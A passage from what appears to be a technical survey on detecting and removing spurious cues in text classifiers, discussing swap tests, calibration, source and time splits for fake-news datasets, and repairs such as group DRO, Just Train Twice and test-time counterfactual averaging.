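Even a few such errors can matter. If 10% of the edits in an inference test change the correct label, and the model correctly lowers its probability for the old label by 80 points on each of them and by nothing on the rest, the average shift is 8 points. That is about the same as the measured effect of negation, although the model has made no mistake. Softened wording would probably cause drops smaller than 80 points. Blind relabelling would find these edits, and the tester could then repeat the calculation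 without them.

*Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) compares ways of removing references to Islam from 200 harmless online comments. Human raters accepted an edit if it was fluent, no longer referred to Islam, deserved the same label as the original and stayed close to its meaning.

| Type of edit | Fluent | Accepted on all four criteria | Mean change in toxicity score |
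|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the words | 46.6% | 33.0% | −0.17 |
| Substitute words about Christianity | 96.5% | 84.5% | −0.08 |
| Rewrite with a language model | 95.7% | 62.3% | −0.15 |

The last column covers only accepted edits, so broken sentences cannot explain the differences in it. Substitution may show a smaller effect because the comment is still about religion, and the classifier may react to religion in general. Each type of edit also succeeded on a different set of comments, which makes the comparison less exact.

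Fryer and colleagues left toxic comments out of the study. Removing a slur would have made many of them harmless. UNMASK's edits to insults have the same problem, because no edit can remove an insult and keep the label if that insult is all that makes the comment toxic.

The choice of raters also matters. Fryer and colleagues did the rating themselves, and they acknowledge that all three of them were white citizens of Western countries. Ghosh and colleagues recruited 25 people in each country they studied. Words like "muslim" and "feminist" had raised the classifier's scores, but Indian raters found them no more offensive than words that had barely affected the scores. Nigerian raters did find the equivalent words for Nigeria more offensive, so some of the classifier's reaction there may have been justified, even if it looked spurious to outsiders. For emergency messages, the right raters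 are the people who decide where to send crews.

### Why passing is weaker evidence than failing

Failing a single well-controlled test shows that the model relies on the cue in at least some texts, but passing shows only that it handled the inputs the testers wrote. Gardner and colleagues make this point about contrast sets, and Ribeiro and colleagues describe the commercial services that passed their fairness checks as merely "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

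Swap tests can put a statistical limit on the failure rate only for inputs like the ones tested. If 300 randomly chosen swaps produce no failures, the true failure rate for such swaps is probably below 1% (about 3 divided by the number of tests, at 95% confidence). This limit doesn't cover a town missing from the list or a shortcut that depends on two cues together, such as a town and a month.

Results from short templates may also change in longer texts. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) found that adding a little uninformative context made the stereotype effects in its tests disappear, while irrelevant features came to dominate the models' predictions. A name that has no effect in "I am going to the movies with a person" could still have one in a full message.

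The number of failures found also depends on what testers are given. In a two-hour trial in which 18 participants tested the same model, those given CheckList's list of language skills and its templates found an average of 6.2 serious bugs, compared with 2.2 for those given neither.

A model could pass all of UNMASK's IMDB tests and still classify reviews by the numeric rating at the end. Ebert and colleagues' BERT model relied on these ratings in the same reviews, but none of UNMASK's ten IMDB patterns covers them, even though a line of code could easily detect them.

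## Testing on other sources, places and periods

A classifier that fails a swap test can still be accurate as long as the cue it relies on keeps predicting the right label. To estimate its accuracy on data from elsewhere, a developer needs to know how often the cue and the label agree in that data, and how accurate the classifier is when they don't.

### From reliance to accuracy

Let *q* be the share of cases in which the cue points to the correct label, *a* the model's accuracy on those cases, and *b* its accuracy on conflict cases. If every case belongs to one of these two groups, overall accuracy is the average of *a* and *b*, weighted by the size of each group:

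accuracy = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

Suppose that *a* is 0.98 and *b* is 0.55.

| Share of cases in which cue and label agree (*q*) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 77% |
| 0.2 | 64% |

The model is the same in all three rows. Each ten-point fall in *q* lowers the score by a tenth of the difference between *a* and *b*, which is 4.3 points here. A random test split from data with a *q* of 0.95 would give only the score in the first row.

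The hardest part of the formula to estimate is *b*. A random test set of 1,000 messages with a *q* of 0.95 contains only 50 conflict cases, so a measured *b* of 0.55 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.41 to 0.69. The predicted accuracy at a *q* of 0.2 could be anywhere from 53% to 75%. Developers should therefore collect extra conflict cases that the model has not trained on. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that image models often correctly classified every conflict case in the training set because they had memorised them. On test images, some of the same kinds of model were almost always right when the cue helped and almost always wrong when it didn't.

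Many texts don't contain the cue, so the formula often needs a third group. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, measured all three groups in film reviews. They inserted an actor's name into 5% of the training reviews, usually Morgan Freeman's for positive reviews and Adam Sandler's for negative ones, and trained a linear classifier on fixed representations from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The classifier scored 87.0% when the name agreed with the review, 75.9% without a name and 57.4% when the name conflicted with the review. Its pooled score for the three groups was 73.9%, 1.6 points below the 75.5% it scored on data like its training set.

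The same cue can also do more harm in some tasks than in others. Grunenwald and colleagues trained classifiers to identify which of two professions a short biography described, after deliberately adding errors to a quarter of the labels. Gender usually predicted the profession in training but pointed to the wrong one in every test biography. Average accuracy was 28.3% for pairs of similar professions, such as attorney and paralegal, and 58.4% for dissimilar pairs, such as rapper and nurse. A model probably depends more on a spurious cue when the genuine evidence is weak, so a value of *b* measured on one task may not hold for another.

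### Why high confidence is not a safeguard

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so it is right about 90% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.9. If the model in the first example were 96% confident in every answer, it would be calibrated at a *q* of 0.95. At a *q* of 0.2, the same confidence would be 32 points too high. The model could easily stay that confident, because the cue that makes it confident is still in the text.

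The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap in each bin:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin × |accuracy − mean confidence|)

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier findings that calibration gets worse under distribution shift, even when a model keeps some of its accuracy. Estimates of accuracy based on a model's confidence also become less reliable. A developer therefore can't substitute average confidence for labelled examples from the new setting.

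Correcting a model's confidence scores on familiar data only partly corrects them on unfamiliar data. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a fine-tuned model's calibration error rose from 0.056 on ordinary text to 0.202 on the same text in capitals. A correction fitted to the ordinary text lowered the error on the capitalised text to 0.160, while one fitted to the capitalised text lowered it to 0.091.

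Good calibration on familiar data doesn't show that a model avoids shortcuts. *The Reliability Paradox* (Bihani and Rayz, 2024) compared five fine-tuned models on eight tasks and concluded that the better calibrated ones tended to rely more on shortcut words. On a grammatical judgment task, BERT had the lowest calibration error of the five (0.11) and the highest share of predictions based on shortcut words (66.7%). But on a question-sorting task, BERT again had the highest share and had by far the worst calibration. The method also counts "awesome" in a favourable review as a shortcut, although the word is real evidence of the reviewer's opinion. The study therefore doesn't establish that well-calibrated models use more spurious cues, but it is a good reason not to treat low calibration error as evidence of sound reasoning.

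### How to split the data

A better test holds back whole sources, periods or regions, so that fewer of the training set's accidental pairings between cues and labels appear in the test data. Each kind of split can still miss some cues.

| Test | How to set it up | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New sources | Put each publisher, office or author entirely in training or entirely in testing | Cues shared by similar sources |
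| New period | Train on earlier texts and test on later ones | Cues that last, such as a house style |
| New region | Keep all texts about a region on the same side of the split | Harm from familiar names, because the held-out names are unfamiliar |
| Independent dataset | Test on texts that other people collected and labelled | Cues that both datasets took from the same source |

A region split that keeps all the Harwick messages out of training makes "Harwick" an unfamiliar name, so the test measures only accuracy without the cue. In the actor experiment, such a test would give the 75.9% accuracy without the cue but miss the 57.4% accuracy on conflict cases. To measure accuracy on conflict cases, the developer should train on messages from Harwick's flood and test on harmless messages from Harwick in a quieter month.

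Developers should remove duplicates before splitting the data. In ISOT, the fake-news dataset whose true articles all come from Reuters, Verma found that 19.4% of the articles in a random test set also appeared word for word in the training set. Repeating a source split several times also helps, because the result can depend heavily on which sources end up in the test set.

For each split, the developer should report overall accuracy, accuracy on conflict cases, worst-group accuracy and the number of examples in each group. The share of texts assigned to each label is also worth reporting, because a model that has lost its usual cue may give nearly every text the same label.

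### What happens when the publishers change

Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, showed how much difference a source split can make. They began with FakeNewsNet, which was built from fact-checking websites. A logistic regression that used only the words in each title scored about 78%, while BERT scored 81% using the title and the article. The strongest signs of unreliable news included "brad", "pitt" and "jenner", because the fact-checkers had mostly selected celebrity gossip with sensational titles.

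They then used NELA-GT-2018, a larger collection in which each article takes its label from the site that published it. In the random split, articles from the same site could appear in both the training and test sets, while the source split kept each site's articles in only one of them.

| Model and input | Random split | Source split |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, title | 77.5% | 67.2% |
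| RoBERTa, title | 85.2% | 70.4% |
| RoBERTa, title and article | 96.9% | 80.4% |

The last figure is an average over five source splits, with a standard deviation of 11.9 points. Results ranged from less than 60% on the worst split to more than 90% on the best. Sites were easier to classify when their articles resembled those of a training site with the same label.

To test whether a model could simply memorise the sites, Zhou and colleagues shuffled the "reliable" and "unreliable" labels among the sites, which made the labels meaningless. RoBERTa still scored 95.0% on a random split, so recognising sites is enough for a very high score. This doesn't prove that the model trained on the real labels also relied on recognising sites.

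#### A benchmark with 488 publishers

Those models are now old, but later work with much more varied data found similar problems. In *Yesterday's News*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) built the misinfo-general benchmark from 4.2 million articles that 488 publishers released between 2017 and 2022. They removed duplicates and masked publishers' references to themselves. The labels come from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates publishers, so an accurate article from an unreliable publisher is still labelled "unreliable".

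They trained DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, with most of its weights frozen. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect classification.

| What the training data left out | Score on familiar kinds of article | Score on the held-out kind |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Other years | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Articles about COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
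| Some topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Less prolific publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience sites | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Other questionable sources | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The pandemic brought many new words into the news but did not lower the score, presumably because established publishers wrote about it much as they wrote about everything else. The score fell considerably when the political leaning of the publishers changed, which a developer who tested only on a new event would have missed.

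The loss on new publishers was moderate, partly because the training data was so varied. When Verhoeven and colleagues trained on only the most prolific publisher of each type, the gap between familiar and new publishers grew from about 0.1 to 0.5, even though hundreds of thousands of training articles remained. ISOT is an extreme case of the same problem, because all its true articles come from a single publisher.

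Verhoeven and colleagues also checked whether the model could identify an article's publisher. It scored 0.18, well below its score for reliability, so they conclude that recognising publishers can't fully explain the model's performance. That conclusion is reasonable for this model, but a model whose weights were not frozen might memorise publishers better.

The model's estimated accuracy varied widely between groups of publishers. It was 92.9% for reliable centrist publishers, 30.9% for questionable right-leaning ones and 7.1% for left-leaning satire. An overall score would not show these differences.

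#### Why date splits give mixed results

Studies disagree about how much time affects news classifiers. Zhou and colleagues tested their 2018 models on each month of 2019 and found no clear decline. Verhoeven and colleagues found that scores fell from 0.46 to 0.33 on other years, but models transferred best between years that shared many publishers. Verma trained on earlier ISOT articles, tested on later ones and found almost no loss, because the publishers' house styles barely changed.

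Kishi and colleagues found a larger loss. BERT trained on the 2019 edition of NELA-GT scored an F1 of 0.787 on articles from that edition and 0.613 on articles from the 2020 edition, which follows the same labelling policy. Between the two editions, the collection grew from 261 to 519 sources, and the share of articles labelled fake in their sample rose from 22% to 52%. The 17-point drop therefore combines the effects of time, new sources and label balance. Testing on the same publishers in both periods would separate the effect of time from that of new sources.

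#### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Kishi and colleagues also trained BERT on each of four datasets and tested it on three. The "Kaggle" dataset comes from a 2018 competition on the Kaggle website. The scores are F1, averaged over the real and fake classes.

| Trained on | Tested on Kaggle | Tested on FakeNewsNet | Tested on ISOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | 0.631 | 0.437 | 0.816 |
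| FakeNewsNet | 0.462 | 0.768 | 0.482 |
| ISOT | 0.354 | 0.224 | 0.999 |
| NELA-GT-2019 | 0.671 | 0.600 | 0.961 |

The model trained on ISOT was 28.5% accurate on FakeNewsNet, where about 25% of the articles are fake. A model that labeled nearly every article fake would score about the same. A rule that treats anything unlike Reuters as fake would also produce this result, but the scores alone can't confirm that the model learned such a rule.

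NELA-GT-2019 has noisy labels because they are based on ratings of publishers instead of individual articles, yet training on it gave the best transfer to every dataset. On the Kaggle test set, training on NELA-GT-2019 beat training on Kaggle's own data. Its size and variety seem to have mattered more than the accuracy of each label, which fits Verhoeven and colleagues' results with fewer publishers.

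### What a drop does not prove

When accuracy falls on new data, the cue that the developer already suspected may not be the cause. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) examines a case where the suspected cue was text length. In Ax-to-Grind, a dataset of Urdu news, fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35. In Notri-Fact, another Urdu dataset, both kinds average about 160 to 170 words.

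XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, scored an F1 of 0.929 when Haroon trained and tested it on Ax-to-Grind. On Notri-Fact, the Ax-to-Grind model called 13,350 of 13,388 articles fake and was right 50.1% of the time. Training on Notri-Fact and testing on Ax-to-Grind worked much better, with an F1 of 0.771. (Haroon reports an average F1 of 0.005 for the failed transfer, but a model that calls everything fake on balanced data would score about 0.33. The figure is probably the F1 for real articles alone.)

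We would expect this pattern from a model that had learned to label long articles fake. But Haroon's only direct test of length was to cut all Ax-to-Grind articles to 50 words and retrain. F1 on that dataset fell only from 0.929 to 0.922, so a model can do well there with much less information about length. This doesn't show what the original model used, and the shortened fake articles were probably still longer than many of the real ones. A more direct test would be to shorten the Notri-Fact articles to about 35 words and see whether the original model started labelling them real.

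Haroon found similar failures between ISOT and WELFake, another English dataset. Classifiers trained on either dataset were about 50% accurate on the other. The average lengths of real and fake articles differ much less in these datasets, so length is a weaker explanation for these failures.

#### Other reasons for a drop

A change in the balance of labels can lower F1 even if the model separates the classes equally well. After removing the Reuters tag, Verma trained a linear model on ISOT's political articles and tested it on ISOT's world news and on fake articles from other sections. F1 fell from 0.9905 on the random split to 0.8067. Only 12% of the new test articles were fake, compared with 46% in the random split, so false alarms made up a larger share of the articles the model flagged. When Verma resampled the test set to restore the original balance, F1 was 0.9427, so the balance of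 labels accounted for about 14 of the 18 lost points.

DistilBERT's F1 fell much more, from 0.9993 to 0.2592, and was still only 0.689 with the original balance. The model flagged about 80% of the new articles as fake. It scored 0.9995 on validation data from the same sections as the training data, so the usual practice of choosing a model by its validation score would not have revealed the problem.

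The new dataset may also be harder for any model. In another of Haroon's experiments, a model trained to detect sarcasm in forum posts scored 0.788 on other forum posts and 0.642 on tweets. Even a model trained on tweets from the same dataset scored only 0.688, so most of the 14.6-point drop seems to come from tweets being harder to classify. A developer can check for this by training a reference model on part of the new dataset.

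Datasets also define their labels differently. Verhoeven and colleagues found that some misinformation datasets include satire and propaganda, while others exclude them. Zhou and colleagues found a FakeNewsNet article labelled "unreliable" although it reported celebrities' reactions to a terrorist attack and included their tweets. A model can be marked wrong on such examples because the training and test datasets define the label differently.

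Topic and style usually change along with the source. FakeNewsNet is mostly entertainment news, while ISOT and Kaggle are mostly politics. Swapping one dataset for another therefore changes many things at once, and comparing the two scores can't separate their effects.

#### Adding an intervention

A developer can estimate how much of a drop in accuracy comes from one cue by changing only that cue in the new test data. Suppose a classifier's accuracy falls from 96% on familiar messages to 70% on messages from a new district. Replacing the place names in the new messages with neutral ones raises accuracy to 79%, while a matched control edit leaves it at 70%. The names then account for about 9 of the 26 percentage points lost. The other 17 could come from other cues, unfamiliar topics or different labelling.

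Errors on conflict cases are not enough to show that a model relies on a cue, because those cases may be unusual in other ways. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore used such errors only as a first screen before editing the texts. The RVL-CDIP audit avoided the problem by removing the litigation codes from the same pages, which left the topics and labels unchanged.

### When the new test set shares the old cue

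A good score on new data can be misleading if the new data contains the same cue. In Verma's test on new topics, all the true articles still came from Reuters, and the linear model separated fake articles from true ones with an AUC of 0.987, where 0.5 is chance. On LIAR, a separate collection of short political statements rated by fact-checkers, its AUC was 0.562. All three of Verma's models were less accurate on LIAR than labeling every statement true would have been. Length may explain part of this failure, since LIAR's statements average 18 words and ISOT's articles about 415.

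ISOT can also be a misleading test for models trained elsewhere. In Kishi and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on Kaggle scored 0.816 on ISOT but only 0.631 on Kaggle's own test set. The language model Llama 3.1, which was not trained on any of these datasets' labels, scored 0.851 on ISOT, 0.667 on Kaggle and 0.604 on FakeNewsNet. One likely reason is that all of these models associate a Reuters dateline or wire-service style with reliable news, and the cleaning that Kishi and colleagues describe would have left both in place. A developer whose only independent dataset was ISOT could conclude that a model transfers well when it mainly recognises a news agency.

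Language models may already have learned about the sources in a supposedly new test set. On a sample of misinfo-general, two reasoning models from 2025 scored 0.46 and 0.52 without training on its labels, while the fine-tuned classifiers scored 0.41. Their written reasoning often mentioned the reputations of publishers and people quoted in the articles. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore think the reasoning models' scores probably overestimate how well they would do on unfamiliar material.

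A cue-only baseline can show whether two datasets share known cues. The developer trains it on only those cues in the first dataset and tests it, unchanged, on the second. If it still does clearly better than always guessing the most common label, the cues predict the label in both datasets. In that case, a high score for the full model on the second dataset is not evidence that it can do without the cues.

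## Removing the dependence and checking that it is gone

Once tests have shown that a classifier relies on a spurious cue, its developers can change the training data, the training procedure or the way they use the model's output. They can also combine repairs.

| Repair | What speaks for it | What it needs or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Collect better data | Breaks the link between cue and label at its source | Time, and access to the missing kinds of text |
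| Delete or mask the cue | Cheap, and works with any model | Loses genuine information |
| Replace names by type | Keeps the sentence readable | The type marker can become a cue |
| Add counterfactual examples | Shows the model that the cue doesn't affect the label | Edits must keep the correct label |
| Reweight or balance groups | Leaves the text unchanged | Someone must label the groups, at least in the tuning data |
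| Retrain the last layer | Fast, and needs little data | Cannot restore what earlier layers have lost |
| Correct at test time | Needs no retraining | Several predictions for every text |

### Changing the examples

In the invented emergency data, 180 of the 200 messages from Harwick are urgent. Adding 160 harmless messages from the town would bring the urgent share down to half, about the same as in the rest of the data. Discarding 160 urgent ones would do the same but leave only 40 messages from Harwick. The new messages should arrive through the same channels as the urgent ones. If they all came from a council newsletter, for example, the newsletter's stock phrases would become a sign of harmless messages.

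When new data is hard to get, developers can add copies of existing texts with the cue changed and the label kept. This is called counterfactual data augmentation. Replacing "Harwick" in copies of the 200 messages that mention it would leave the originals 90% urgent, so the developer also needs to put "Harwick" into copies of messages about other towns. If there are 2,000 such copies and half are urgent, the urgent share of messages that mention Harwick falls to (180 + 1,000) / 2,200, or about 54%.

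### Cleaning and masking a COVID-19 classifier

In *Enhancing Disinformation Detection with Explainable AI and Named Entity Replacement*, González Silot, Martínez Cámara and colleagues (2025) repaired a RoBERTa-based model that detects false claims about COVID-19. They had trained it on Constraint, a set of 10,700 social media posts, after replacing each web address with `$URL$`. SHAP gave high scores to the dollar sign and "URL". The model also gave weight to "southern" and "cdc".

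They deleted URLs, hashtags, emoticons and user names, retrained the model and ran SHAP again. Names now stood out, including Rwanda, Tanzania, Nicaragua and Netflix. "Bolivia" scored highly in a post about the country approving the use of chlorine dioxide. Such names were rare in the data and sometimes appeared mostly with one label. The team therefore replaced every name that a named-entity recogniser found with a marker for its type (person, organisation, location or miscellaneous) and retrained the model again.

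They tested the original and repaired models on two other sets of COVID-19 posts, CTF and COVID-19 Fake News, then repeated the experiment, training on each of those sets instead. The scores are F1 multiplied by 100.

| Trained on | Tested on | Original | Repaired | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Constraint | 98.50 | 96.95 | −1.55 |
| Constraint | CTF | 31.49 | 54.00 | +22.51 |
| Constraint | COVID-19 Fake News | 55.04 | 58.98 | +3.94 |
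| CTF | CTF | 96.50 | 96.50 | 0 |
| CTF | Constraint | 26.10 | 66.31 | +40.21 |
| CTF | COVID-19 Fake News | 30.95 | 41.89 | +10.94 |
| COVID-19 Fake News | COVID-19 Fake News | 99.14 | 90.29 | −8.85 |
| COVID-19 Fake News | CTF | 54.16 | 52.93 | −1.23 |
| COVID-19 Fake News | Constraint | 25.37 | 66.71 | +41.34 |

These absolute scores are more useful than the paper's percentages, which are inconsistent. For example, the first gain on CTF is about 25% in the text but 71% in the table. The table also lists the rise from 30.95 to 41.89 as 1.29%, although it is about 35%.

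Five of the six outside scores improved, some greatly. The two largest gains were on Constraint, where the original models scored only 26.10 and 25.37. A model that gave every post the more common label would score about 34, so these models were wrong more often than they were right. Some of their cues may have pointed to the opposite label in the new data. Even after repair, they scored about 30 points lower on Constraint than the repaired model trained on it.

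The experiment doesn't show how much of this improvement came from masking names, because the text given to the repaired models in the table also had URLs, hashtags, emoticons and user names removed. González Silot and colleagues report the steps separately only for Constraint's own test set, where F1 fell from 98.41 to 97.80 after this cleaning and to 96.34 after replacing names. These figures differ slightly from those in the table. Testing each step on the outside sets would separate their effects.

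The third dataset's makers had already removed links, hashtags, emojis and user mentions, so replacing names was probably the main change to its training text. The model's score on that dataset fell by almost nine points, which suggests that names carried much of the information about the label. That information could have been spurious, genuine or both. The 41-point gain on Constraint can't be attributed to replacing names alone, because the repair also cleaned the Constraint posts used for testing.

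### Names whose associations change over time

A name may predict one label this year and another next year. Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to the Future*, counted names in news posts from the Chinese social network Weibo. Among posts that mentioned Donald Trump, 3% of the 29 from 2010 to 2017 were fake, compared with 67% of the 144 from 2018. Among posts that mentioned Lionel Messi, the share rose from none of 8 to 89% of 95 over the same periods.

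*Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset* (Murayama, Wakamiya and Aramaki, 2021) compared several ways of masking names to reduce this problem. One method used Wikidata, a public database, to replace each person's name with the office they held or, if none was listed, their occupation. "Barack Obama" in a 2015 article and "Donald Trump" in a 2020 article both became "President of the United States". This removes the person's identity but keeps their role, which a generic "person" marker would lose.

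Their cleanest test used MultiFC, a collection of headlines from fact-checking organisations. They trained BERT on 3,508 headlines from 2012 to 2015 and tested it on 2,389 from 2016 to 2018, so the collection stayed the same while the period changed.

| Treatment of names | Accuracy on later headlines |
|---|---|
| No masking | 63.9% |
| Type markers for all names | 63.9% |
| Offices for people, type markers for other names | 64.4% |
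| Delete all names | 65.9% |
| Offices for people, other names unchanged | 66.4% |
| Offices for people, delete other names | 67.1% |

Type markers alone made no difference. The best method gained 3.2 points, or about 76 more headlines classified correctly. This gain is much smaller than most of the improvements in the COVID-19 experiment, but it is better evidence about names because nothing else in the text changed.

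Results varied more when the test data came from a different dataset. A model trained on MultiFC scored 53.0% on Constraint without masking and 68.9% when offices replaced people's names. On celebrity news, the same replacement lowered accuracy from 66.0% to 59.0%, although that test set had only 100 articles. Masking also usually lowered accuracy slightly on data from the training source. For example, deleting all names lowered accuracy on a random split of MultiFC from 68.1% to 65.6%.

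Zhu and colleagues kept the names in the text and tried to stop the detector from depending on them. They trained two models together, one that read the whole post and one that saw only its names. During training, the combined prediction was

probability of fake = σ(0.8 × score from the whole text + 0.2 × score from the names)

where σ converts a score into a probability. An extra term in the loss pushed the names-only model to predict the label by itself. Once that model accounts for what the names predict, less error remains for the main detector to correct by learning the same associations. After training, the developers discard the names-only model and use the detector alone.

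On Weibo posts from 2018, the method raised the macro-averaged F1 of five detectors by between 1.1 and 2.6 points, with BERT rising from 76.0 to 77.1. Gains on English celebrity news were between 0.1 and 1.1 points. The method also helped on ten months of data from a working detection system in 2021, though one detector's accuracy fell slightly. The training also randomly dropped or masked some words and names, which may account for part of the gain. All of these figures measure accuracy on later news. Measuring how much the detectors' reliance on names fell would require a name-swap test.

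### Giving the worst group more weight

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it can almost ignore the 20 harmless messages from Harwick, which make up 0.2% of the invented dataset. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave an algorithm that works for large networks. In outline:

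1. Divide the training examples into groups by cue and label, and give each group the same weight *q*.
2. Draw some examples and calculate the model's loss for the groups they belong to.
3. Multiply each of those groups' weights by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the model by gradient descent, with each group's loss multiplied by its weight.
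5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 each and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2. With η set to 1 to make the effect visible, one round changes their weights to 0.27 and 0.73. The model then learns more from the second group until that group's loss falls.

Group DRO fails if the network memorises its training data, because the loss is then close to zero in every group and no group has a clearly higher loss to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues saw this with BERT on MultiNLI, which they grouped by label and by whether the hypothesis contained a negation. When they trained until the model had learned nearly every example, worst-group test accuracy was 66.4% with group DRO and 65.7% with ordinary training. When they stopped much earlier, it was 77.7% with group DRO and 66.0% with ordinary training, while average accuracy was 81.4% and 82.8% respectively.

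A simpler method, sampling equally often from every group, had worked well on two image datasets but gave a worst-group accuracy of only 64.8% on the same task. Sagawa and colleagues think it overemphasised the rarest group, which had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. Group DRO can adjust the groups' weights as the losses change instead of keeping them fixed.

#### Just Train Twice

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid most of that labelling by using a first model's mistakes to find examples that may be conflict cases:

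1. Train an ordinary model for a limited time, so that it learns common patterns but does not memorise the exceptions.
2. List the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Make a new training set in which each of those examples appears several times and every other example appears once.
4. Train a second model on the new set.
5. Choose the length of the first training run and the number of copies by worst-group accuracy on a small validation set with group labels.

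The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy. The groups in CivilComments depend on the label and on which identities a comment mentions.

| Method | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.4% / 67.9% | 92.6% / 57.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 78.6% / 72.6% | 91.1% / 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 81.4% / 77.7% | 88.9% / 69.9% |

Just Train Twice did almost as well as group DRO on the worst group in CivilComments, but less well on MultiNLI. The mistakes on MultiNLI included 67.1% of the worst group's examples, but only 2.2% of all the mistakes came from that group, so they were a poor guide to the conflict cases. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the toxic and harmless labels gave about the same worst-group accuracy as group DRO on CivilComments. Balancing needs no group labels, so a developer should try it first.

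The validation labels in step 5 are essential. On an image task that spuriously linked birds to their backgrounds, the method reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy when Liu and colleagues tuned it for the worst group. When they tuned it for average accuracy, worst-group accuracy was 62.5%, below the 72.6% they got from ordinary training. A validation set of 119 images was enough for this task. The method reduces labelling, but someone still has to know which cue to label.

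### Retraining the last layer

Deep feature reweighting assumes that a network has learned the genuine features but gives too much weight to the spurious ones. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed the method, which has three steps:

1. Train the classifier in the ordinary way.
2. Pass a small set of held-out texts through it, with equal numbers from each group, and save the numbers that reach the last layer.
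3. Fit a new logistic regression from those numbers to the correct labels, and use it in place of the old last layer.

The held-out set matters because the model may have memorised its original training examples. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing those examples worked less well.

They supported the assumption with the bird images. A network trained with 95% agreement between bird and background reached 73.8% accuracy on its worst group. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey at test time, the same network reached 93.7%, so it had learned to recognise the birds. But in artificial images where a simple cue always agreed with the label and the genuine feature was much more complex, retraining the last layer did not fully recover the genuine feature.

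Retraining only the last layer may not be enough for text classifiers. Chew and colleagues tried it on the Amazon reviews they had filtered by "book" and "movie". Retraining on 5% of the unfiltered data raised accuracy on unfiltered reviews containing either word from 53.3% to 83.1%, and using all of the data raised it to 88.9%. A model trained on unfiltered data from the start scored 95.6%. On toxic comments, retraining the last layer raised accuracy from 50.3% to at most 78.0%, compared with 82.2% for the model trained on unfiltered data.

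These results fit the earlier finding that fine-tuning moves the representation of "movie" towards negative words, which a new last layer cannot undo. Limiting how far fine-tuning could change the language model worked better in both tests. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) instead train the new classifier on features selected from all the layers, because the network may have discarded useful information before the last one.

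Results also depend on the task. In the UNMASK experiments, retraining the last layer gave the best result on toxic comment classification but greatly lowered worst-group accuracy on natural language inference.

### Correcting predictions at test time

Sometimes a developer can use a model but not retrain it. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, correct its predictions instead. An editor, usually another language model, writes a version of the input for each possible value of the cue. The classifier scores every version, and the system returns a weighted average of the scores:

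corrected probability = sum over cue values *s* of (*w*ₛ × probability given by the model when the cue is *s*)

If the weights don't depend on which value was in the original text, and the edits change only the cue, neither does the result.

Averaging the predictions for different place names with equal weights usually ranks messages correctly but gives inaccurate probabilities. Suppose "Harwick" multiplies the odds of "urgent" by 19, and "Tarnley" divides them by 19. A message whose other content justifies a probability of 0.90 gets 0.99 with the first name and 0.32 with the second, for an average of 0.66. This is too low, but a message with less evidence of urgency would get an even lower average, so the order is still correct. Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, averaging with any fixed weights gives the same AUC as the best predictor that ignores the cue.

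The best weights depend on how often each cue value occurred with similar content in the training data. The paper estimates them from the probability that the language model assigns to each edited text. This can fail if the model's text probabilities don't match the pattern its classifications follow, or if edits for one value read less naturally. A procedure called Select-CTTA therefore checks three things on unlabelled test data:

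- whether changing the cue shifts the model's log odds enough to matter;
- whether the estimated weights nearly always favour the same value;
- whether the weights and the classifications reflect the same association.

If any check fails, it uses equal weights.

Matton and colleagues tested six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on two tasks. In the first, the models classified biographies as those of attorneys or paralegals after training on data in which gender matched the occupation 95% of the time. In the second, they judged mathematical solutions that came with a user's opinion. Both test sets reversed the training association, so the user's opinion was misleading. The figures are average AUC.

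| Task and training | No correction | Select-CTTA | Retrained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, trained on text and labels | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Occupation, trained on labels only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Mathematics, trained on text and labels | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Mathematics, trained on labels only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |

The correction also helped models that had not been fine-tuned. Their AUC rose from 0.113 to 0.609 on mathematics but only from 0.762 to 0.792 on occupations.

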